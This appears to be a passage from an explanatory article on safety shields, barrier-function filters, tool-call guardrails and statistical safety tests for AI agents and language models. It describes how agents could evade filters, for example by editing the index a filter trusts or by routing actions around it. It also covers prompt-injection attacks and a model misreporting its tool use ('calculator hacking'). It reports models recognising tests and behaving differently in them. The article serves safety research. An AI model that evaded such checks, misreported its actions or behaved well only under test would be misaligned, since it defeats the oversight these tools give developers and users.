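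To build the shield, the algorithm combines the specification with an abstraction, a coarse model of how the water level can change, to form a game. On each turn, the environment picks any water level the abstraction allows, and the controller picks a valve setting. The controller wins if it never breaks the specification. The algorithm starts with all the states that satisfy the specification, removes those from which the environment can force a violation, and repeats until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining states are the safe set. For the tank, the game has only 602 states.

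The resulting shield prevents the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds. In that time, up to 6 litres could flow in while nothing flows out. A critic that checks only the current level would not flag a problem at 95 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far. The violation may be impossible in the real environment, so the shield can block harmless actions. A coarse abstraction takes less computation to analyse but makes the shield block more of them.

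### Control barrier functions

Robots move through a continuum of states, so no program can list them all. Engineers can instead describe the safe set with a control barrier function B. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) uses the convention that B(x) is at most zero in the safe set and positive in every state the robot must avoid. Many other papers reverse the signs.

Suppose the robot's state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the control input, such as an acceleration. The filter requires:

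∇B(x)·f(x) + ∇B(x)·g(x)u ≤ −α(B(x)).

The gradient ∇B(x) measures how B responds to small changes in each part of the state. The first term is therefore the rate at which B would change without any control input, the second is the change due to the input, and their sum is the total rate of change of B. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge of the safe set, B is zero, so the right side is zero and B cannot rise. Deeper inside, B is negative, so the right side is positive and B can rise, but the limit on how fast it rises tightens as the robot nears the edge. In continuous time, this condition replaces the induction step.

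Many inputs may satisfy the inequality. If the policy proposes u₀, the filter chooses the input that solves:

minimize ‖u − u₀‖² over the available inputs u, subject to the inequality above.

The filter minimizes the squared size of the correction. If the policy's proposal already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged. The problem is a quadratic program, because the objective is quadratic and the inequality is linear in u. Computers solve such problems quickly, and Knoedler and colleagues ran their filter 100 times per second on a laptop.

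Suppose a slow robot can directly set its speed u towards a wall. Let D be its distance from the wall in metres, B = −D and α(B) = 5B. The inequality becomes u ≤ 5D. At 0.4 metres, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second, so the filter reduces a proposed speed of 3 to 2 and leaves a speed of 1 unchanged. The limit shrinks in proportion to the distance, so the robot never reaches the wall.

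A car needs a different barrier function because its driver controls acceleration and the brakes take time to reduce its speed. The function B = v²/(2b) − D is the stopping distance minus the distance available, where v is the car's speed and b is its maximum braking deceleration. At the edge of the safe set, where the two distances are equal, the inequality requires full braking.

Finding a valid barrier function B is the hard part for complicated machines. Knoedler and colleagues simulate a recovery policy and record its worst moment. They prove that this gives a valid B if the worst moment always falls within the simulated period. When they simulated only 5 seconds for a Segway, they overestimated the safe set and the filter failed, but 10 seconds was enough.

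### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee assumes that the environment model is sound, the specification is complete, a safe action is always available, the filter checks every consequential action, and the policy can't alter the filter's inputs or code. The policy still matters because it determines how often the system enters a situation where one of these assumptions is false.

Knoedler and colleagues tested the effect of an unsound model by flying a small quadcopter on six random trajectories, with an obstacle where each trajectory was densest. With α set to 5, a filter that assumed perfect dynamics let the quadcopter collide every time. A version that allowed for disturbances kept it safe, but it considered only the worst of 64 sampled disturbances over 5 seconds, so it doesn't guarantee safety against others. The simpler filter also avoided collisions when α was small enough,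 but someone has to find a value that works.

A strong policy can turn a rare modelling error into a common one. Suppose the inflow to the water tank sometimes reaches 2.5 litres per second instead of 2. If the valve opens at 93 litres and nothing flows out, the level reaches 100.5 litres after three seconds and the tank overflows. A policy that keeps the tank half full will never reveal the error, but one that earns more reward for a fuller tank will repeatedly open the valve at 93 litres.

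Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that the specification holds until the environment contradicts the abstraction. The game used to construct the shield counts such a contradiction as a win for the controller, so the shield as constructed would allow every action from then on. Engineers need a separate rule for this case, such as switching to a simple backup controller. Without one, an agent that could cause a single reading that the abstraction rules out would no longer be restricted by the shield.

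Even with a perfect model, the shield enforces only what is in its specification. The water tank's specification doesn't require enough hot water for a household, so an energy-saving policy might keep 5 litres in the tank all day and satisfy every rule. A better optimizer is more likely to find such an omission.

Whether a safe action is available depends on the machine as well as the calculation. If the car's brakes have lost 10% of their power and it starts braking at the calculated limit of 20 metres per second, it hits the wall at about 6 metres per second. From 15 metres per second, it would stop with over 9 metres to spare. A cautious driver might never notice the weak brakes, but a policy that earns reward for speed will spend much of its time at the limit. Stopping isn't always a safe fallback. For fixed-wing aircraft, Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling path that can be followed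 indefinitely.

The filter also has to control every route to a harmful effect. The file agent's archiving script deleted files without a second check, and a more capable agent could write such a script itself or ask a person to run it. Engineers can make this condition more likely to hold by giving only the filter the credentials needed to delete files, so that attempts through other routes fail.

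Finally, the proof fails if the agent can change the data the filter relies on. Suppose the file filter allows a deletion whenever an index lists a backup of the file. An agent that can edit the index could add a false entry, and the filter would then let it delete a file that has no backup. Keeping the filter's code and records on a system the agent can't write to would prevent this, unless the agent is capable enough to break into that system.

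### When a filter permits small risks

In many environments, every action carries some risk, so no filter can guarantee zero violations. Probabilistic shields, like the one in the Snake experiment, limit the risk instead. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines an action's risk as the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at most a threshold δ. If no action meets the threshold, it allows those with the lowest risk. It can also treat other agents as adversaries, which means assuming their worst-case behaviour.

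However, a policy doesn't have to behave as safely as possible afterwards. With δ = 0.001, it can take another risk of 0.001 at the next step. If it does this at each of 1,000 steps, and each action has that chance of causing an immediate violation, the probability of at least one violation is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

For a policy that takes such a risk only ten times, the probability is about 1%. We would therefore learn little from testing the shield with a cautious policy about how it performs with a reward-seeking one, which will take the allowed risk wherever that brings more reward.

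If the model is correct and the risk calculation covers an unlimited number of future steps, 63% is also the worst case over 1,000 steps, because each permitted action can remove at most 0.1% of the remaining chance of staying safe. This bound fails if the calculation covers only a fixed number of steps. One of Pranger and Könighofer's code examples covers 15 steps, so an action that made a violation unavoidable at step 16 would have a calculated risk of zero. The shield would detect the risk only after it could no longer prevent the violation.

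*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier design that compares each action with the safest one available. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no higher than the lowest available risk. With δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice that lowest risk. Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield never removes the safest policy, but this does not show that every remaining policy is safe. If a zero-risk action exists, the shield allows only zero-risk actions and the ordinary invariance proof applies. But if the lowest risk is 0.001 and δ = 0.5, the expected risk may double at each step, and after ten doublings the bound exceeds 1 and no longer limits the risk.

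To bound the risk over a whole episode, the filter has to account for the risks the policy has already taken. The simplest solution is to divide the total allowed risk equally among the steps. Keeping the risk of a 1,000-step episode below 1% would then require a per-step limit δ of 0.00001. This is needlessly strict, since it forbids a single risk of 0.5% even if the rest of the episode is harmless.

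A more flexible filter would keep a running risk budget β. Before it passes an action, it assigns a budget β′ to each possible next state so that:

the average of β′, weighted by the probability of each state, is at most β.

Every violation gets a budget β′ of 1, and every other state gets at least the lowest risk achievable from there. Since the average budget never grows and every violation has a budget of 1, the probability of a violation can't exceed the initial budget under any policy. The safest action always qualifies if the initial budget covers its risk. The proof is the same as the invariance proof, with the budget included in the state.

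Suppose the budget is 0.01 and the policy proposes an action with a 0.4% chance of an immediate collision. The remaining budget β′ must satisfy 0.004 × 1 + 0.996β′ ≤ 0.01, so the filter can pass the action only if it reduces the budget to about 0.006 and the safest way to finish the episode stays within that amount.

Such a filter needs accurate probabilities for the whole episode, because small errors accumulate. If the model underestimates every action's risk by 0.0001, the error adds up to almost 10% over 1,000 steps. The budget also applies to each episode separately, so an agent that can start new episodes gets a new budget each time. With a budget of 1%, 10,000 episodes could produce 100 violations on average.

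### Formal rules for tool calls

Language-model agents act through tools, for example to issue a refund or change a booking. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) introduces a filter that checks each proposed tool call against rules written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also verify mathematical proofs. LeanGuard runs a call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no check ends in an error. Requirements can refer to earlier events, such as whether the customer confirmed the exact exchange the agent is about to make.

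Sankar and colleagues prove that any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formal meaning of its rules. These rules concern only the proposed call, the current state and earlier events. Refusing a call therefore never breaks them, so LeanGuard doesn't have to plan ahead as the water tank's shield does. The proof doesn't show that the rules are complete. The researchers also state that the guarantee depends on accurate observations and on every consequential call passing through the filter.

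The researchers tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecom company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks. They wrote 45 rules to cover the parts of the companies' policies that a filter on tool calls can enforce. LeanGuard gave the agent only a refusal in some runs, and named the broken rule and added a hint in others.

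| Condition | Tasks solved | Episodes with a forbidden call | Episodes flagged by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 72.7% | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| LeanGuard, bare refusal | 68.9% | 0% | 5.6% |
| LeanGuard, with explanation | 70.9% | 0% | 6.5% |

Without the filter, agents executed a total of at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data across all five models, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. The true number may be higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented.

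With LeanGuard, agents executed no forbidden calls, because LeanGuard runs only the calls it admits. This result confirms that the software works as intended, but it doesn't measure how well the rules capture harm. With two other guardrails, ToolSafe and Progent, agents executed forbidden calls in 1.6% and 2.6% of episodes, and neither rate differed significantly from the rate with no filter. But a forbidden call here is one that violates LeanGuard's own rules, which gives LeanGuard an obvious advantage.

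The bare refusals reduced task success significantly (p = 0.007). The drop when refusals came with explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.21), but these refusals may still reduce success. With them, success fell by 7.9 percentage points in the retail tasks, and from 86.5% to 82.2% when the 4-billion-parameter model attempted 100 tasks four times each.

An agent could also use the explanations to search for harmful calls that LeanGuard admits. The proof guarantees that it won't find one the rules forbid, however often it tries, but it may find one they permit. In these tests, explanations mostly seem to have helped agents comply. Blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and agents more often met the missing requirement and then repeated the call successfully.

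The last column of the table comes from a language model judge that looked for breaches of the companies' full written policies. Some of its flags were mistakes, such as 18 objections to roaming for customers whom the system had recorded as abroad. Others concerned conduct that the formal rules didn't cover, such as transferring a customer to a human agent too early. A few arose because LeanGuard applied its rules correctly to false input. In these experiments, another language model stood in for the trusted confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded consent incorrectly.

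LeanGuard also reduced the success of deliberate attacks on a benchmark called DTap. In direct attacks, the malicious instructions are in the request itself, and in indirect ones they are hidden in data the agent reads. With explanations, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the agents had permission only to read data, and their success on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks better show how the filter performs when the permissions suit the work, because few of them required changes to data. In telecom, ordinary success stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

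LeanGuard allowed no calls that changed data in any of the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. Among attacks judged only on the agent's text, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

The shell is a general-purpose tool that can do almost anything on a computer. LeanGuard blocked 2,728 shell commands because it couldn't determine their effects. Blocking them preserves the guarantee, but a coding agent that couldn't run such commands would be much less useful.

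### Guardrails that learn the safe set

Nobody has equations for how a website or a customer will respond to an agent, so *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to estimate the safe set. Its guardrail, ReGuard, learns a safety value, which is the smallest distance from failure the agent would reach if it acted as safely as it could from now on. If the estimated value for a proposed action is zero or below, ReGuard replaces it with an action from a recovery policy learned at the same time.

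If the safety value were exact, the states from which the agent can avoid failure would form the largest possible safe set, and the invariance proof would apply. But ReGuard's value is an estimate from a fine-tuned language model with 1 billion parameters. In a simulated driving task, the model read descriptions of the car's position and the obstacles around it. When the recovery policy drove by itself, it failed in 18.8% of runs. A version trained by the same method but with access to the simulator's true state failed in 13.2%.

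ReGuard also missed 44% of the unsafe proposed actions, meaning those from which its own recovery policy would fail to save the car. The agents in these tests had not trained against ReGuard. A policy that had could learn to favour the actions ReGuard misses, much as the Road Runner agent learned to die where the Blocker didn't detect the danger.

Looking further ahead than the next action still made a large difference. Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it learned the constraint set instead of the safe set. Because it warned too late, even pairing it with a recovery policy that drove well by itself barely increased the number of successful runs.

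ReGuard worked with three driving agents of different sizes without retraining. In a shopping task, it kept the total within budget for seven of eight starting carts, but GPT-4o did equally well without special training. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs simulators that report harmful outcomes reliably, which many tasks for language-model agents don't yet have.

A learned filter can still provide a guarantee for every policy if someone verifies it after training. Knoedler and colleagues note that a neural network can serve as a barrier function if engineers first certify that it satisfies the required conditions. This is a difficult calculation for a robot with known dynamics. Developers of a web-browsing agent have no sound model to check the network against, so they have to rely on statistical tests, whose results depend on the policy they sampled.

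## What statistical safety tests guarantee about a trained policy

A statistical test supports a claim about one policy on inputs like those in the test. Suppose the file agent's developers freeze its weights after training and run it in 3,000 new sessions, drawn at random from the kind of work it will do. People check every session and find no lost files. If the true violation rate were p, the chance of seeing no violations would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the developers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. A single violation would have raised the bound to about 0.16%.

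The calculation works for any policy, however it learned to act. But it assumes that the sessions are independent and correctly labelled, and that nobody used them to build or choose the policy.

### Choosing among 20 candidates

Suppose the developers instead have 20 frozen versions of the agent, test them all on the same 3,000 sessions and release one that had no violations. A version with a violation rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing. If all 20 have that rate and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

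The usual correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of candidates, which leaves 0.25% for each. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.0025 gives a bound of about 0.2%. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so testing 20 instead of one only doubles it. The correction holds even if the candidates tend to fail in the same sessions, but the developers must have finalized all 20 before seeing any results.

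### Training on the test's verdicts

If the developers train the agent on the verdicts, neither bound applies. The agent could memorize how to handle the 3,000 sessions and still destroy files in every other session.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, provide a way to calculate how much protection is lost. If everything the developers have learned from the test fits in k bits, it can have led them to at most 2ᵏ different policies. The correction for 20 candidates then works with 2ᵏ in place of 20. Applied to the file agent, it gives these bounds for a policy that passes all 3,000 sessions:

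| Use of the test | Possible policies | Bound on violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| One finished policy | 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 policies fixed in advance | 20 | 0.2% |
| Up to 20 policies in turn, pass or fail only, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 0.2% |
| 20 policies in turn, pass or fail only, continuing after a pass | about 1 million | 0.56% |
| One round of training on all 3,000 separate verdicts | 2³⁰⁰⁰ | 50% |

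Stopping at the first pass weakens the statistical guarantee very little because the developers can have seen only failures before each new attempt. Dwork and colleagues prove a more general result for tests that return only yes or no and close after a set number of attempts or a set number of one of the two answers.

Even with a bound of 50%, the trained agent may be much safer than before, but the old sessions can no longer establish this.

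Dwork and colleagues also show how misleading a reused test can be. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples with random labels, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They kept only the features whose correlation with the labels had the same sign in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these features appeared to be over 63% accurate on the test set. Their remedy compares each result on the training data with the result on the test data. It reports only that the two agree, unless they differ too much, in which case it reports the test result with noise added. This prevented the false improvement, although the experiment used weaker settings than the proof requires.

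Drawing fresh sessions is simpler if the developers can collect enough of them, and they can then use the old ones for training. They need new sessions after every update because the bound applies only to the weights they tested. If they update the agent weekly and want at most a 5% chance per year of passing a version that exceeds the bound, they can divide the 5% by 52 to get the error probability allowed for each test. Each clean test on 3,000 fresh sessions then gives a bound of about 0.23%.

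### High-confidence RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) builds such a separation into the training of language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, extends Safe RLHF.

The method begins with two models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model learns which answer is more helpful, and the cost model learns which is more harmful. The developers then divide their prompts into a training set and a safety set.

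The policy trains only on the first set. It maximizes reward, with a KL penalty, subject to:

average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the permitted average cost. The second term is a safety margin, so this constraint is deliberately pessimistic. K has one part for the noise in each training batch and another for the margin the policy will need in the final test. Chittepu and colleagues multiply these parts by 4 and 2, because a policy that has trained repeatedly on the same prompts can look safer on them than it is. As in Safe RLHF, a Lagrange multiplier enforces the constraint.

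The finished policy then answers the m prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers. The algorithm computes an upper bound on the average cost:

U = average score + t × (standard deviation of the scores) / √m.

Here t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on δ, the allowed probability of error. If U is at most τ, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developers might go back to the original model. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and δ = 0.1, the average score must be below τ by a margin of at least about 0.10.

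The algorithm returns an unsafe policy only if U is at most τ while the true average cost is above τ. U would then be below the cost it is meant to bound, which happens with probability at most δ. This proof does not use the pessimistic constraint. The constraint only makes the policy more likely to pass, so a badly chosen K would cause rejections without weakening the guarantee.

The t-test assumes that the average score is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for large samples unless rare answers have enormous scores. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that scores be bounded. This test is stricter, and if scores run from −20 to 20, the margin in the example grows from 0.10 to about 0.68.

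The guarantee also limits how often the whole procedure releases an unsafe policy, not the share of released policies that are unsafe. Suppose 99 of every 100 candidates are slightly over the limit and pass 10% of the time, while the other is safe and always passes. The procedure then releases about ten unsafe policies for every safe one, even though δ is 0.1. Developers who keep training new candidates until one passes would release an unsafe policy most of the time.

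### The experiments

Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with δ = 0.1, which permits a failure rate of 10%. None of the resulting policies was unsafe on a large separate set of prompts. Zero failures in 30 independent runs would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, but these runs were not fully independent because the researchers resampled each training set from the same data. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe policy.

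In a second experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with average cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. They ran each setting only once, which they acknowledge can't establish a failure rate.

Both experiments used the learned cost model to decide whether a policy was safe. GPT-4 provided some separate evidence by comparing the policies' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the HC-RLHF answer as less harmful in 46 cases and the Safe RLHF answer in 29, with 25 ties.

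### Harm outside the bound

The bound applies to the cost model's average score, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost model misses. If the cost model rates dangerous medical advice as harmless, the policy can give that advice in every answer and still pass the test. Testing on more prompts would only estimate the same wrong score more precisely.

An average can also hide rare failures. If 99% of answers have a cost of −5 and 1% have a cost of +20, the average is −4.75, well below a limit of zero. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026), a later paper with the same first author, constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its average.

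HC-RLHF's training also doesn't determine what a cost of zero means. Its cost model learns only from comparisons, which determine only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave the comparisons unchanged but could make a passing policy fail. Dai and colleagues set the zero point by adding terms that push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out of HC-RLHF, so an average cost below zero doesn't by itself mean the typical answer is harmless.

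Two critics can also disagree about whether a change made a policy safer. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, increasing the weight on cost when choosing among a model's answers made the chosen answers less harmful according to a separate cost model, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed. The researchers suspect that GPT-4o-mini hardly distinguishes harmlessness from helpfulness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. They may well be right, but only human ratings of the answers could settle the question.

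### What Certifiable Safe RLHF certifies

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that Safe RLHF's cost model is unreliable. They found that it reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. It rated a refusal to help someone obtain secret government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". It can also rate harmful answers as safe when they avoid such words.

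They also object to training on comparisons. When people compare two harmless answers, one still has to count as more harmful, which raises its score. With k answers to a prompt there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. In their example, five answers are enough to give a harmless answer a positive cost. This error isn't inevitable, because the example holds the safer answer's score at −0.9. If training could lower that score too, it could rank the answers correctly and keep both below zero.

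Their own cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 answers that people labelled safe or unsafe. To test it, they had policies trained with each method answer 1,000 prompts, applied both cost models to the answers and asked experts to review the results:

| Policy | Cost model | Answers passed | Unsafe according to experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 786 | 72 (9.2%) |
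| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 94 | 8 (8.5%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Certifiable Safe RLHF | 898 | 56 (6.2%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 230 | 13 (5.7%) |

The new cost model accepts many more safe answers than the older one, but the answers it accepts are no more likely to be safe. The older model rejected 91% of the answers from a policy trained to satisfy a model of that kind. This is odd, so the comparison may not have used the older model as Dai and colleagues intended.

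The certificate itself concerns the training objective. In place of an adjustable multiplier, Pandit and colleagues use a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit d:

maximize R(π) − λ max(0, C(π) − d).

Here R(π) and C(π) are the average scores from the reward and cost models. By the theorem, if every reward lies between −R_max and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, the optimal policy exceeds the cost limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The proof is that the best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε would lose more through the penalty than it could gain in reward.

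The proof assumes that the policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward, but the theorem allows negative rewards. If that policy's average reward were as low as −R_max, a policy that exceeds the limit could earn up to 2R_max more. Doubling the penalty, so that λ is at least 2R_max/ε, repairs the proof.

Even then, the theorem covers only a policy that maximizes the objective exactly, and training a language model doesn't guarantee that. Pandit and colleagues choose λ by experiment and don't use R_max. In one of their tests, λ was 30 and the cost limit was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the repaired condition, the theorem would rule something out only if R_max were below 7.5. An average cost of 0.5 would allow half the answers to have the maximum cost.

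The certificate covers only the cost model's scores, so it also doesn't account for the 56 unsafe answers that the cost model passed. If the prompts were a random sample and the experts' labels were correct, the experts' review shows with 95% confidence that at most about 8% of the answers this cost model passes from this policy are unsafe. A developer can use the same kind of audit to close the gap in HC-RLHF, by having people label a fresh random sample of the final policy's answers, including those the cost model passed.

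People also compared the two policies' answers on 1,172 prompts, many of them attempts to trick the model into giving harmful answers. They preferred Certifiable Safe RLHF for harmlessness in 677 cases and Safe RLHF in 455. The new method may therefore be an improvement, regardless of how much its certificate guarantees.

### When deployment differs from the test

Even if every test answer is labelled correctly, the bound can fail when users' requests differ from those in the test. Suppose the file agent causes losses in 5% of sessions on shared drives and in no other sessions. If shared drives make up 1% of the test sessions, the violation rate in the test is 0.05%, and the agent has about a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 sessions. If 20% of real sessions involve shared drives, the violation rate in use is 1%, ten times the bound of 0.1%. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee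 assumes the same distribution of prompts in training and deployment. They also state that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

OpenAI measured how well tests that resemble real use forecast misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed its last response and had an unreleased model write a new one. A language model grader checked the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments.

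Across 60 comparisons for three models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same, but it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real software, such as how tools behaved. With a perfect simulation of the software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A confidence interval would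 not have included this kind of error, because it accounts only for sampling uncertainty.

The same grader produced both the forecasts and the actual rates, so both would omit any misbehaviour it consistently missed. The forecasts therefore need the same human audit as a cost model does.

A test can miss very rare failures even if it matches deployment perfectly. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations and would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10 million, a developer would need about 30 million conversations without a failure. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but this works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky.

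Misbehaviour rates also varied considerably over time within a single deployment, often more than they did between models, though changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this. Developers therefore have reason to repeat a test on recent conversations even if they haven't updated the policy.

### Policies that recognize a test

A policy that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Suppose the file agent recognizes 99% of the test sessions and is careful in all of them. Only about 30 of the 3,000 sessions then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognize the test. If those 30 contain no violations, the bound on its violation rate in unrecognized sessions is about 9.5%, not 0.1%.

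Williams and colleagues measured how easily a model can recognize tests. They collected records of GPT-5.2's work on several standard evaluations, in real conversations and in their simulated deployment, then asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test. The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of standard evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. It often relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

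This shows that the tests are recognizable, but not that GPT-5.2 recognized them while working. The researchers also searched its reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment. They found these in 1.2% of the records in one group of alignment evaluations and 26.8% in another, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. These figures may understate how often the model recognized a test, because it can do so without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it studied distinguish evaluation from deployment in their internal activations.

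It is harder to establish how recognising a test affects behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of those where it did not. The tasks in the first group may also have been more obviously dangerous, so recognition may not have caused the difference. In one case, the model's reasoning stated that it was probably in a test and that refusing might be correct, but the model carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

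Experiments that change a model's beliefs about testing provide stronger evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Schoen and others (2025) changed how often models acted covertly by inserting or removing reasoning about being tested. It also cites other work which found that the size and direction of such effects differ between models, so developers can't correct a test result by a standard amount.

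Making tests harder to recognize is a better remedy. In the simulated deployment, all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real conversations. But it may not be possible to disguise tests for every risk. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that some risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody seems to use these models for yet, so a model could reasonably suspect a test however realistic the details are. For such tasks, passing a test is weak evidence of safety, and developers have more reason to use a filter whose guarantee holds whether or not the policy knows it is being tested.
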